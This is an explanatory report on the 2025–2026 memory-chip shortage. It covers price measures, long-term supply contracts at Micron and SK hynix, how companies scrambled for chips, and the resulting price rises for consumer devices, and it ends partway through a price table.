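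Rojas cites an estimate from the consulting firm Deloitte that the cost of DRAM for AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and would increase fourfold over the full year. The forecast fourfold increase is close to the 3.8-fold rise implied by TrendForce's contract figures.

Shop prices include the costs and profits of everyone between the chip maker and the customer, and shops may also be selling stock they bought months before. Deng (2026) reported in July that the cost of key memory products in Shenzhen had jumped fivefold (*In China’s electronics hub, a memory chip crisis is hitting consumers hard*). The Korean reporter 김 (2026) summarised the same findings as increases of up to fivefold over the past year (*AI發 수요 폭증에 '메모리' 품귀… 화창베이 컴퓨터값 줄인상*), which makes fivefold the largest increase rather than the typical one.

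Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* reports that DDR5 and similar memory cost six times as much as a year earlier, and up to ten times the lowest price the site had ever tracked. The tenfold figure therefore measures the rise from each product's lowest price, whenever that occurred. The headline's example is 128 gigabytes of DDR5 for $3,399, or about $27 per gigabyte.

The price buyers in China paid for a used smartphone rose tenfold within about a year, from around 20 yuan ($3) in 2025 to 200 yuan ($28) by March 2026, according to The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor price surge* (2026). Traders in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei market were stripping the memory from discarded phones and selling it at 40 to 60 percent of the price of new chips.

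The price of a scrap phone can rise faster than the price of its memory because the cost of removing and cleaning the chips stays much the same. In an invented example, this work costs 30 yuan per phone. If the chips sell for 50 yuan, a trader can pay up to 20 yuan for the phone. If they sell for 230 yuan, the trader can pay up to 200 yuan, which is ten times as much, although the chip price is only 4.6 times as high.

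The table compares these measures. The multiples for TrendForce, Counterpoint and flash are calculations from the published changes.

| What the price covers | Period | Multiple of starting price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM, average contract price | Q4 2025 to Q4 2026 (part forecast) | About 3.8 | TrendForce; Q2 estimated |
| Conventional DRAM, average contract price | Q3 2025 to Q4 2026 (part forecast) | About 5.5 | TrendForce; Q2 estimated |
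| All DRAM, revenue per bit | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 4.5 | Counterpoint |
| Flash, revenue per bit | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 4.4 | Choi |
| DRAM for AI servers | 2026 (forecast) | 4 | Deloitte, in Rojas |
| DRAM, in Nikkei's report | End of 2025 to autumn 2026 | More than 2 | 이데일리 |
| Memory products in Shenzhen | Year to July 2026 | Up to 5 | 김 |
| Memory in shops | 12 months | 6 | Tom's Hardware |
| Used phones in China | 2025 to March 2026 | 10 | The Korea Daily |

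For shoppers and laptop makers, "four- to sixfold" describes the rise in memory prices between late 2025 and late 2026 better than "tenfold" does. That is still a very large increase. Mims wrote in January 2026 that someone who had bought pallets of memory chips a year earlier would have at least doubled their money. Most of the rise came after he wrote that.

### Why contract prices kept rising when spot buyers held back

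By autumn 2026, many smaller buyers were holding back. Memory merchants in Huaqiangbei reported that sales had fallen 20 to 30 percent going into October, according to Chinese state television figures in The Korea Daily. 이데일리 reported that some companies in China and elsewhere were putting off purchases because DRAM had become too expensive. In late November, *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that TrendForce saw DRAM buying slow.

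Weak sales like these tend to stall spot prices, though the reports don't give the prices merchants charged. Contract prices meanwhile kept rising. TrendForce expected PC makers to pay 13 to 18 percent more for DRAM in the last quarter of 2026, even as laptop shipments fell, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026).

Many spot buyers are small PC builders and module makers, whose customers won't pay above a certain price. The largest contract buyers are cloud companies. TrendForce estimated in July that the supply of ordinary server modules would grow by only 15 to 20 percent in 2027, much more slowly than shipments of server processors. Even cloud companies with enough memory for the rest of 2026 were therefore building up stocks for 2027.

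Memory makers can also keep prices up in a weak market by supplying less. TrendForce found that demand for graphics memory fell short of expectations in the summer of 2026, but prices still rose because makers had moved capacity to other products. Memory makers were still delivering the volumes they had promised PC makers for the year, but their shift towards servers left less DRAM for PCs beyond those volumes.

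Timing can produce the same divergence. Suppose a chip's spot and contract prices both start at $10, and a shortage immediately raises the spot price to $30. If quarterly contract talks raise the contract price by at most half each time, it goes to $15, then $22.50, then $30. The contract price rises for three quarters while the spot price stays at $30. A purchasing manager can learn little from a flat spot price without also knowing whether it is above or below the contract price.

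A spot price above the contract price suggests that contract prices will rise further, because chipmakers can point to customers willing to pay more. If the spot price falls below the contract price, buyers have a reason to resist the next increase. A PC maker might then buy some chips from traders and order fewer from Samsung. A cloud company has less choice, because it needs far more server memory than traders could supply.

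For this reason, a weak spot market is better evidence of small buyers' demand than of AI demand. It may not be good evidence even of small buyers' demand when traders are hoarding, and 김's report on Huaqiangbei includes the complaint that only people who had hoarded stock made money. Buyers who postpone an order may also have to return once their stocks run out.

Contract talks give better evidence that memory makers are losing bargaining power. TrendForce saw early signs of this in flash by July 2026. PC makers had built up large stocks of storage drives and were resisting further price increases, so talks dragged on and suppliers became more flexible. Flash for phones had also become easier to buy. TrendForce still expected flash contract prices to rise 10 to 15 percent that quarter, because data centres kept buying.

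Demand from cloud companies might fall without any earlier sign in the spot market. TrendForce found that American cloud companies accumulated unused DRAM in the second quarter of 2026 because a shortage of server processors had slowed the assembly of new machines. It expected the companies to keep buying. If they used up their stocks instead, contract orders could drop even while small buyers were still short of chips.

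## How chip makers divide supply through long-term contracts

Many cloud companies have secured their memory years ahead, which is new in this industry. Buyers used to settle most volumes and prices by the month or quarter. Even long-term deals rested on verbal agreements, Peter Lee, a semiconductor analyst at Citigroup, told The Wall Street Journal. A laptop maker could order less than it had promised during a glut, and a chip maker could sell to a higher bidder during a shortage.

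Memory makers and buyers both now want binding contracts of up to five years, according to Lee. Buyers may have to pay 25 to 30 percent of the purchase cost in advance, or share the cost of a new factory. Elon Musk reportedly offered Samsung a financial guarantee for a new factory. A buyer who helps pay for a factory takes on some of the risk that it will sit idle after the boom. That risk had made memory makers slow to build.

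Chip makers shifted toward long-term contracts over about a year. In October 2025, SK hynix said customers were ordering memory before it was made, even conventional memory, according to Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*. In March 2026, Micron announced its first five-year agreement, which differed from earlier long-term deals in its specific commitments (MarketBeat (2026)). By July, long-term agreements made up about 40 percent of Samsung's contracts, according to a Korean news report cited by TrendForce.

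### What a Micron agreement contains

In June 2026, Micron explained to investors the terms of its long-term contracts, which it calls strategic customer agreements. They typically run from 2026 to the end of 2030, or for three years with car companies. Each customer commits to a volume for each year. The agreements are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer must pay for the agreed volume whether or not it wants the chips.

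The agreed volumes also ration supply. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, said that customers had wanted to sign for more, and that Micron spent much of the negotiations explaining that it could not supply that much (AllMind, *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*).

Most of Micron's largest agreements have a price floor and a price ceiling. Each quarter, Micron and the customer negotiate a price within that range, based on the market. The ceiling is the market price of the second quarter of 2026, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said in *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, Platform Aeronaut's transcript of the company's main call. A few agreements, worth a modest part of the total, have a fixed price or no price limits.

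The ceiling applies only to existing products. Micron can charge a premium for newer ones, such as DDR6 or the next generation of HBM, and the two sides will negotiate that premium later. A cloud company therefore does not yet know what the newest HBM will cost in 2029.

Micron keeps the floor price secret, but its margins give a fair idea of it. Mehrotra said even at the floor, gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would be well above the peak of any past cycle. An analyst on the call put the previous peak at about 62 percent. Micron's margin was about 85 percent in the spring of 2026, so memory that sold for $100 cost about $15 to make. Selling the same memory for $40 would leave a margin of just over 62 percent. If costs stay the same, the floor has to be well above 40 percent of the ceiling.

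Micron's price floor appears to be about half its ceiling, based on the minimum revenue from its agreements. If customers bought only the agreed volumes at the lowest allowed prices, 14 of the 16 agreements signed by June would bring in about $100 billion, or some $22 billion a year. Mehrotra said the agreements covered about a quarter of Micron's revenue, and a quarter was then running at $42 billion to $50 billion a year. The estimate is rough because the volumes may change from year to year.

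Average contract prices for conventional DRAM rose about 4.3-fold between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so a floor at half the ceiling would still be about twice the old price. Memory under these agreements could not return to 2025 prices before 2031 unless Micron renegotiated.

### Deposits and prepayments

Customers backed the 16 agreements with $22 billion in security, about $18 billion of it in cash and the rest in letters of credit, which are payment guarantees from banks. Micron can spend the cash as it likes. Chief financial officer Mark Murphy said the cash was not a prepayment, since Micron will return it as customers fulfil their contracts, mostly in the second half of the term.

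The $22 billion is about 22 percent of the agreements' minimum value, not far below the 25 to 30 percent that Lee describes. But a prepayment reduces later bills, while Micron's customers pay full price for their chips and get the deposit back separately. A deposit therefore ties up more of a buyer's cash than a prepayment of the same size.

According to Sadana, Micron's contract has no clause that lets a customer leave. If a customer fails to buy what it agreed to, Micron can deduct money from the deposit and still claim the rest of what the customer owes. These terms are stricter than Fortune (2026) described when it wrote that customers who walk away do not get their money back.

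### What Micron has presold

By its next earnings call, on 30 September, Micron had signed ten more agreements. The September figures come from 이.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Minimum future revenue | About $100 billion | About $150 billion |
| Deposits and guarantees | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Latest end date | 2030 | 2031 |
| Share of Micron's revenue over the term | About 25% | At least 35% |

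이 notes that the Journal reported Micron had presold at least $150 billion of memory. The figure is a minimum because it assumes the lowest prices and volumes that the contracts allow. "Presold" could mislead, since customers have not paid $150 billion. Faisal puts Micron's customer deposits at only $12.75 billion, which is probably the part of the $32 billion that Micron had received by then.

The $150 billion total is also less impressive beside Micron's current sales. The company expected revenue of $61.5 billion in the following quarter. At that rate, it would take in that much in a little over seven months, whereas the agreements spread it over more than four years. If prices stayed at the ceiling, the same volumes would bring in roughly $300 billion, assuming the floor is about half the ceiling.

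Micron also said customers had committed to more than 75 percent of its 2027 output. That share is over twice the 35 percent of revenue in the table, so it probably includes shorter contracts, such as those for most of Micron's 2027 HBM.

### A contract with a floor and a ceiling

Suppose a server company agrees to buy one million memory modules a year for five years. The market price is $100 when it signs, and the contract sets a ceiling of $100 and a floor of $60. The table shows the result for one year at different market prices.

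| Market price | Contract price | Buyer, compared with the market | Maker, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $100 | Saves $100 million | Gives up $100 million |
| $100 | $100 | No difference | No difference |
| $80 | $80 | No difference | No difference |
| $50 | $60 | Pays $10 million extra | Gains $10 million |
| $25 | $60 | Pays $35 million extra | Gains $35 million |

The maker gives up ten times as much if the price doubles as it gains if the price halves. It may still find the contract worthwhile, because $100 is already an exceptionally profitable price and the floor guarantees good profits in a slump. The guaranteed sales also make it easier to justify a new plant.

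The buyer's greater risk is committing to a fixed volume. If weak demand lowers the market price to $50, the server company may need only 600,000 modules. It could buy those on the open market for $30 million, but under the contract it owes $60 million for the full million. Selling the 400,000 surplus modules at the market price would recover $20 million, if the contract allows resale and the company can find buyers in a glut.

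### What "sold out through 2029" means at SK hynix

News reports said both that SK hynix had sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029 and that it had agreements with 14 customers covering just over half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. These claims seem to conflict, but both come from the company's earnings call of 28 October 2026.

SK hynix's "sold out" figure includes both the volume under signed agreements and the demand it was still discussing with customers, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Signed contracts cover a little over half of the chips the company can make in 2027, and it expects the customers now in talks to take the rest.

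SK hynix said these talks were based on customers' specific purchase plans and were very likely to lead to orders. Asked about HBM, it said customers were requesting more than twice what it could supply. It is reasonable to expect orders, but the requests probably overstate what customers need, since buyers in a shortage often ask several makers for the same chips.

Chip makers can rely on signed volume much more than on expected demand. SK hynix's agreements normally last five years and keep the price within an agreed range that follows the market, according to 권's *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (2026). They also require deposits to turn purchase plans into orders. Some customers have asked for longer contracts. The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion* reports that the company had signed about ten customers when it first published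 its terms.

SK hynix plans to keep the contracted share of its capacity near the present half and to use the rest flexibly as the market changes, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026). A buyer without an agreement can therefore still hope to get some of its chips in 2027, but will have to compete for them at the current market price.

Samsung may go further. Faisal reports that it aims to have 60 to 70 percent of its capacity under contract by 2030, and cites a Korean report that contracts already cover most of its capacity for 2027 to 2029. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless the second includes expected demand, as SK hynix's "sold out" does.

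### Who is left out

Smaller buyers have trouble meeting the terms. If Lee's 25 to 30 percent applies to the full value of a five-year contract, a company that spends $2 million a year on memory would have to pay $2.5 million to $3 million at the start, more than it spends in a year. It would also have to promise to buy the same chips in 2030, even though it may not know what it will be selling next year.

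Chip makers have little reason to make exceptions for small companies. SK hynix, for example, can commit half its capacity by negotiating with 14 customers. Small companies therefore buy from distributors and traders, at prices that follow the spot market and with no guarantee of supply. An ordinary supply agreement may not protect them. Faisal reports that Framework, a small American computer maker, said suppliers had pulled out of agreements and that it had to cut the memory in PCs its customers had already ordered.

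Smaller customers can also get long-term contracts. Of Micron's first 16 agreements, nine were with smaller customers in the car industry, four with very large customers, and three with medium-sized ones. General Motors is one of the 16, according to S&P Global. Car companies build the same model for years, which makes their needs easier to predict. Micron has started making DDR4 in Virginia partly for them. The agreements also include makers of consumer devices, though Micron did not name them.

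The contracts also push price increases onto everyone else. TrendForce's July 2026 survey, *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases; Server DRAM Contract Prices Expected to Rise* (2026), found that several American cloud companies had multi-year agreements that limited further price increases. It gave this as one reason why server DRAM prices would rise by only 13 to 18 percent that quarter.

TrendForce forecasts that memory priced at $100 in the second quarter of 2026 will cost an average of about $130 by the end of that year and between $140 and $170 by the end of 2027. Under Micron's terms, a customer paying the ceiling price would still pay $100 for the same chips, while buyers without agreements would pay more than the average.

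Long-term contracts also leave a smaller market to absorb any change in supply or demand. If chip makers produce 5 percent less than expected and half of the expected output is under contract, buyers without contracts get 10 percent less. The same effect would help small buyers in a glut, because makers would have to sell the entire surplus outside their contracts. Prices would fall sooner for these buyers than for the cloud companies, which would have to wait for their price floors to expire.

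### If demand fell

A mild fall in demand would not strain the contracts, because buyers and makers could agree on lower prices each quarter until they reached the floor. If market prices fell below the floor, buyers would want to renegotiate. Trefis' *Micron Stock's Next Leg Higher Could Hinge On A New Kind of* (2026) asked whether the agreements were strong enough to stop customers from walking away in a downturn. Micron had not published its terms at the time, and the ban on cancellation partly resolves the question.

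Deposits alone would not keep a buyer in a contract during a severe slump. In the example above, a deposit of 20 percent of the contract's minimum value comes to $12 per module. If the market price falls to $25, the buyer pays $35 more than the market price for every module it takes. Losing the deposit would be cheaper, so the buyer stays only because the maker can also sue for the rest.

The security also shrinks over time, because Micron returns most of the deposits in the second half of the term, from about mid-2028. The new plants should be adding the most supply then, so prices are most likely to fall below the floor when Micron holds less of its customers' money.

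No slump has tested these agreements yet, but the solar industry had similar ones. During a shortage in the 2000s, solar companies signed long take-or-pay contracts for polysilicon, the raw material of most solar cells. New plants then opened, the price collapsed and many buyers tried to renegotiate. Hemlock Semiconductor, an American supplier, sued a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld for failing to buy what it had agreed to. A US court awarded Hemlock about $793 million in 2016, but the award was of limited use because the buyer could not pay. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year.

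The largest cloud companies are far richer than SolarWorld was, so they are more likely to bargain than to default. They would have some leverage, because a memory maker with surplus chips would want their next orders. The maker might let them take the chips over a longer period, or lower the floor in return for a contract extension. Either change would reduce the maker's income during a slump, which is when the floor is meant to protect it.

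## How companies searched for chips

Companies whose contracts did not cover all the memory chips they needed had to search for the rest. The largest sent executives to South Korea, and one of the smallest looked through eBay listings. Searching could not increase the world's output of new chips, so when one company found some, there were usually fewer left for the others.

### Visits and staff in South Korea

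By late 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, had sent executives to Samsung and SK hynix to lobby for supply, according to Reuters reporting carried by Macao News. "Everyone is begging for supply," one person told Reuters. Microsoft and Google were competing for the same chips, according to the Reuters report in Cyprus Mail.

The Korea Daily reports, citing industry executives, that a year later large technology firms had set up lodgings right outside Samsung's plants so their staff could check supply and delivery schedules every day. The newspaper describes the firms as AI companies. Their names are not public.

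Daily checks make sense because a contract may guarantee a volume for the quarter, while a factory needs its chips on a particular day. Suppose a server maker uses 4,000 memory modules a day, 16 in each server, and has 60,000 in stock, enough for 15 days. If a delivery due in 12 days comes a week late, the assembly line stops for four days and the company builds 1,000 fewer servers. If an employee learns of the delay immediately, the company has two weeks to move stock from another plant or change its production plan.

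Keeping an employee in South Korea costs little for a company of this size. At the $3 per gigabit that Team Group quoted in September, the conventional DRAM in one Vera Rubin rack would cost about $1.3 million, several times the cost of keeping an employee there for a year. It is less clear what the employees obtained. They might have gotten a delivery moved forward or claimed chips that another customer had turned down.

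Smaller companies sent their chief executives. Marques McCammon, who runs Karma Automotive, a Californian maker of luxury electric and hybrid cars, visited South Korea four times in six months to meet chip suppliers. The trips required little besides his time, but it is unclear how many chips they secured.

General Motors and Ford had an easier route to memory chips, as both signed long-term supply agreements with Micron in July 2026 (Gil, 2026, *The RAMpocalypse Is Starting to Hit the Auto Industry*). GM still expected higher commodity costs, including DRAM, to reduce its 2026 results by $1.5 billion to $2 billion.

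For a company like Karma, getting the chips probably matters more than their price, because it cannot sell a car whose electronics don't work. A car with 16 gigabytes of DRAM would contain about $384 worth at Team Group's price, and somewhat more for chips that meet automotive standards. A luxury carmaker can absorb that expense.

Companies have made such trips before. During a parts shortage around 2000, managers from Palm, which made handheld computers, flew to Japan, Taiwan and South Korea to beg for components, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Parts shortage plagues makers of tech gadgets*. One of them asked a Japanese supplier to raise a monthly order from 10,000 parts to 150,000, and the supplier asked if he was sure. Demand fell the next year, and Palm took a charge of more than $200 million for excess inventory.

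### Musk's offers to Samsung

Elon Musk had considered having Tesla make its own memory. In late January 2026 he said the company could "hit the chip wall or make a fab" (a chip factory), according to Insurance Journal's *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (2026). Building a fab would not have been a quick solution.

Musk also tried to buy from Samsung. He reportedly offered its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, a long-term purchase agreement. Lee replied that other companies were offering the same and asked what more Musk could do. Musk then offered to guarantee the financing of a new Samsung factory, and Lee gave the same answer.

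The Journal's account comes second-hand from Cal Kawaja, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Capital Group, who said at a conference in June that Musk had told him the story. People tend to tidy stories when they retell them, and the repeated reply makes this one suspiciously neat. It is also unclear when the two men spoke or whether Samsung sold Tesla any memory as a result.

The substance is believable, though. Micron's customers were already putting up billions of dollars in deposits, so Lee could truthfully have said that Musk's first offer was not unusual. A financing guarantee was worth even less to Samsung. It would have promised to repay lenders if Samsung failed to, but lenders had little reason to doubt Samsung while its DRAM revenue was soaring. Lee may also have been bargaining, since a seller benefits from telling a customer that others are offering as much.

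Tesla did get chips from elsewhere. On its earnings call of 22 July, Musk reportedly called the memory shortage "very, very real" and said Micron had supplied Tesla with a significant volume, though he gave no figure. Tesla needs memory for its cars, robots and AI data centres, so even a large delivery might cover only part of its demand.

### What a war room does

Some companies formed dedicated purchasing teams that worked in war rooms six days a week, according to 이. A war room brings together people from separate departments, such as buyers, engineers and product managers. They have to make decisions together in a shortage because a buyer who finds 50,000 chips needs to know the same day whether they will work in the product.

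The team first compares the chips on hand and on order with each factory's planned output to work out when a part will run out. Some companies respond by stockpiling. Lenovo, the largest PC maker, admitted in 2025 that it was stockpiling, according to *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* by the blogger Jeff Geerling, who compared the practice to the run on toilet paper in 2020.

When a chip is going to run out, engineers look for a substitute. Two DDR5 chips can meet the same standard and still behave differently at full speed, so engineers test the new chip in the finished device at high and low temperatures. They may also have to change the firmware that sets up the memory at start-up. *The RAM Crisis Is Forcing PC Makers to Team Up* (Barr, 2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that HP, Asus and Acer have begun using small amounts of memory from China's CXMT. They use it only in laptops sold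 in Asia, so they still need other chips for the American market.

The computer maker Framework did the same with storage. It used to buy its solid-state drives only from Sandisk, but added Adata and Phison after what it called "extensive validation", according to PC Gamer's *Framework says DDR5 memory costs remain fairly stable*. Customers may notice small differences between the drives.

Redesigning the product is harder. DDR5 and the low-power LPDDR in phones have different electrical connections, so switching between them requires a new circuit board. The company has to test the board and often get it certified again, which can take months. By then the other type of memory may be just as scarce. Smaller phone and laptop makers have redesigned products anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*.

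The team also decides which products get the chips. When memory is scarce, the best use of it is usually the device that earns the most per gigabyte, which may not be the one with the highest profit per unit. Suppose a company has 32,000 gigabytes of memory and earns $200 on a laptop with 16 gigabytes or $300 on one with 32. It can build 2,000 of the 16-gigabyte laptops and earn $400,000, or 1,000 of the 32-gigabyte laptops and earn $300,000. It may still build some 32-gigabyte laptops because it has promised them to shops or does not want to lose its best customers.

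### How Framework rationed its memory

In July 2026, suppliers to the laptop maker Framework demanded more than twice their previous price for LPCAMM2, a removable module of low-power laptop memory. Framework raised its own price from $439 to $800 for a 32-gigabyte module and from $849 to $1,600 for a 64-gigabyte module, according to TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices overnight* (2026).

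Mangalam (2026) reports in *Framework is downgrading some Laptop 13 Pro orders* that Framework halved the memory in some existing orders. Later orders with 64 gigabytes went down to 32, and some orders for do-it-yourself kits and mainboards went from 32 to 16. Halving the memory in each order lets the same supply serve twice as many customers. Much of the burden fell on the customers, who got a less capable computer than the one they had chosen.

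In September, Framework found a "limited quantity" of cheaper modules. It lowered its prices and gave refunds to people who had paid the higher ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Framework cuts 32GB and 64GB memory prices for new Laptop 13 Pro*. A company that keeps searching can therefore find cheaper memory even while average prices are rising, though a small lot like this does not last long.

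Framework prices its DDR5 kits close to the average cost of all its purchases. If it holds 3,000 kits that cost $200 each and buys 1,000 more at $400, the average is $250. That is well below the market price, so a reseller could buy Framework's kits and sell them at a profit. To prevent this, Framework had stopped selling memory without a computer in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Framework releases monthly update about memory and storage pricing woes*. When Framework's average is above the market price, the company tells customers to buy their memory elsewhere.

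### Five chips at a time on eBay

Purism, an American company that makes laptops and phones running its own version of Linux, has bought memory on eBay in lots as small as five chips, Pritchard reports. Five chips would be useless to Lenovo, but Purism's orders are much smaller. In mid-November its crowdfunding campaign for a $1,599 phone had attracted 43 orders towards a target of 2,500, according to Purism's *Librem 5 v2* (2026). If each phone needed one DRAM chip, a lot of five would cover more than a tenth of those orders.

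Despite Purism's search for memory chips, its founder, Todd Weaver, listed the Librem 14 laptop and Librem Mini PC as out of stock in April 2026, with new versions in development. Memory may not have been the only reason they were out of stock.

Buying chips in small lots is expensive even if the seller asks a fair price. If an employee who costs $75 an hour spends two hours finding, ordering and checking five chips, the work adds $30 to the cost of each. The same two hours would add three cents per chip to an order of 5,000.

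Other small companies buy used memory openly. James (2026) reports in *Commodore drops Callback flip phone by $100* that Commodore, a revival of the 1980s computer brand, cut the price of its Callback 8020 flip phone by $100 to $399, partly by fitting recycled memory chips as standard and partly by leaving out the earphones. The recycled memory therefore saved less than $100 per phone. Buyers can pay extra for new chips. Geerling had predicted this kind of salvage in 2025.

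### Counterfeit, used and mismatched parts

Buying used memory is reasonable if the seller discloses that it is used. On an open marketplace, a buyer often cannot tell where a chip came from. The seller may have taken it off an old circuit board, or sanded off its label and printed one for a better chip. A genuine new chip can also be the wrong variant for the buyer's board. Electronics buyers can test for most of these problems.

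| Problem | How a buyer can detect it |
|---|---|
| Small or slow chip with a false label | Wipe the label with solvent; compare an X-ray with one of a genuine chip; write to every address and read the data back |
| Used chip sold as new | Look under a microscope for old solder, scratches and uneven contacts |
| Chip that failed the maker's tests | Run it at full speed while hot, when weak memory cells lose their charge faster |
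| Genuine chip of the wrong variant | Check the full part number against the board's design, then start up a test device |

Writing to every address matters because a quick test can miss a false capacity. If a seller labels an 8-gigabit chip as 16-gigabit, the first half of the test may show no errors. In the second half, new data can overwrite the old, and the error appears only when the tester reads the first half again.

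The most reliable check is to open the package with acid and read the markings on the silicon, but this destroys the chip. A company that buys 1,000 chips can spare a few. If a tenth of the batch is bad, testing 22 chips at random gives it about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip. For a company that buys only five, destroying one raises the cost of the other four by a quarter and reveals little about them if they came from different sources.

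Skipping the tests can cost more than running them. If 2 percent of chips are bad and each board uses four, about 8 percent of the boards will fail. Someone then has to find the faulty chip and replace it without damaging the board, or throw away a board whose other parts may be worth more than the memory.

Suspect chips have also turned up in finished products. Some resellers bought cheap versions of the Raspberry Pi, a British single-board computer, and replaced the memory with higher-capacity chips "of dubious origin", according to Tyson (2026), in *Raspberry Pi locks boards to factory RAM capacities in firmware*. Raspberry Pi responded by making each board work only with its original amount of memory. This stops the resellers, but it also prevents other owners from upgrading their boards' memory.

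### Thefts

The Journal also reported thefts of memory chips and a remark that the chips had turned into gold bars. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip weighs roughly a fifth of a gram, so at $48 it costs about $240 a gram. Gold would have to rise to about $7,500 an ounce to match that.

No known police report or court filing matches these memory thefts. The documented cases involve other data-centre goods. In the largest, a truck carrying $11.4 million of Nvidia hardware disappeared after leaving Oakland, California, and authorities are investigating, according to ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reports in *More Than $11 Million In Nvidia Hardware Stolen From Truck* that the truck had the logo of a food transport company. It left on 29 August with six pallets bound for Texas, but Oakland police say the theft was reported only on 13 September,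 according to BriefTea's *Nvidia loses $11.4 million worth of chips in truck theft*. Police had announced no arrests by early November.

In June, authorities recovered $1 million of data-centre equipment and $300,000 of copper wire at a truck stop near Chicago. Morales (2026) points out in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists* that such specialised equipment is probably hard to resell. Ordinary memory is much easier to resell because it fits millions of computers and loose chips have no individual serial numbers. The lack of documented memory thefts may therefore mean that companies keep them quiet or that they are still small.

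Theft has had little effect on supply. In *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, Rogelberg (2026) puts the value of stolen AI hardware of all kinds at $150 million, less than a thousandth of what DRAM makers earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### How common the practices are

The stories are good evidence that the shortage affected companies of very different sizes, but they don't reliably show how many companies have a war room or buy on eBay. Reporters covering a shortage look for the buyers who are struggling most, not those with secure five-year contracts. The evidence also varies in quality, since McCammon and Purism are named buyers, while the accounts of staff beside Samsung's plants come from unnamed executives.

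In June 2026, American industry groups reportedly told the Trump administration that the shortage threatened companies from carmakers to medical device manufacturers. The groups wanted the government to support more memory production, so they had a reason to stress the danger. Their warning was also about the shortage rather than how companies searched for chips, and many of their members may simply have paid their usual distributors more.

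SK hynix has long-term contracts with only 14 customers, so regular meetings in South Korea are probably limited to large customers and a few persistent smaller ones like Karma.

Some companies gave up searching for chips. Pine64, which makes inexpensive Linux phones, tablets and single-board computers, has stopped all manufacturing until at least mid-2027 because of shortages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pine64 halts all Linux hardware manufacturing through at least mid-2027*.

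## How the cost of memory reached the prices of MacBooks, Xbox consoles and Echo Dots

A company that finds enough memory still has to absorb the cost or pass it on to customers. Pine64 stopped making its products, while Apple, Microsoft and Amazon raised their prices between June and September 2026. Most of these new prices were two to five months old when The Wall Street Journal described the effect on holiday shoppers in November.

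### What a device maker can do

The simplest way for a device maker to respond to higher memory costs is to accept lower profits. HP's finance chief told investors in February that memory prices were roughly doubling from one quarter to the next, and that operating profit in the PC business would stay below HP's usual range for the rest of the year, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn't dodge the memory chip*. HP was also raising prices, changing the parts in its computers and cutting other costs.

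A manufacturer can keep a product's price the same but put less memory in it, which shoppers may not notice. Dell, HP, Lenovo and Asus all raised prices or reduced the memory in their products. Some companies turned to older parts. In June, the chip maker AMD brought back an old gaming processor, largely because it uses DDR4, an older type of memory that was cheaper than DDR5, according to Consumer Reports. The saving on new memory may not have lasted, because by September DDR4 chips cost more per gigabit than DDR5 chips. The processor still suits people who already own DDR4.

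A company can raise a product's starting price by dropping the cheapest model, without repricing the others. In May, Apple stopped selling the $599 Mac mini, a small desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of storage. The cheapest remaining model cost $799 and had twice the storage. In June, Apple brought back the 256-gigabyte version at $799, a third more than it cost in April, according to posts collected in Tsai's *Apple Hardware Price Hikes* (2026).

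Microsoft instead announced the end of its 2-terabyte Xbox console, which has the most storage and would probably have needed the largest price rise (Xbox, 2026). McNeal (2026) notes in *Amazon hikes prices on Echo speakers, Kindles, Fire TV sticks, and more* that other companies cancelled products, including handheld game consoles, before they went on sale. Cancelling makes sense when too few people would pay a price that covers the higher costs.

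A maker's stock of chips and the dates of its contracts determine how soon it has to choose. If a company holds a four-month supply of memory, a laptop it builds in June contains chips it bought in February. A company that buys each month and keeps little in reserve pays the higher price almost at once.

How much of a rise in memory costs a company can absorb depends on its profit margin and on what customers spend later. A company that earns $400 on a laptop can give up $50, while one that earns $25 would lose money on each sale. Makers of game consoles and smart speakers may also earn money from games, subscriptions or shopping, so they have a reason to keep device prices low.

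Competition limits price rises less when every competitor faces the same shortage. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Oreskovic that consumer brands can price themselves out of the market, and that it is hard to predict at what price this happens. By June, Apple had less reason to worry about this because the largest Windows PC makers had already raised their prices.

### The price changes of 2026

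The table gives US prices, rounded to the nearest dollar. Apple's prices come from BNN Bloomberg's *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket* (2026; a Reuters report), KOAA's *Gadget prices are rising as chip shortages squeeze the tech industry*, Tsai, and Charlton's *iPhone 18 Pro Starts at $1,199, Pro Max at $1,299* (2026). The Xbox prices come from Wilson's *Xbox prices are going up yet again*, and Amazon's from Herrera's *Amazon quietly hiked prices on Echo, Fire TV, Kindle, and eero overnight* (2026). The old iPhone prices are for the equivalent iPhone 17 models. A dash means no reason is listed.

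| Device | Old price | New price | Rise | Date | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17% | 25 June | Memory and storage |
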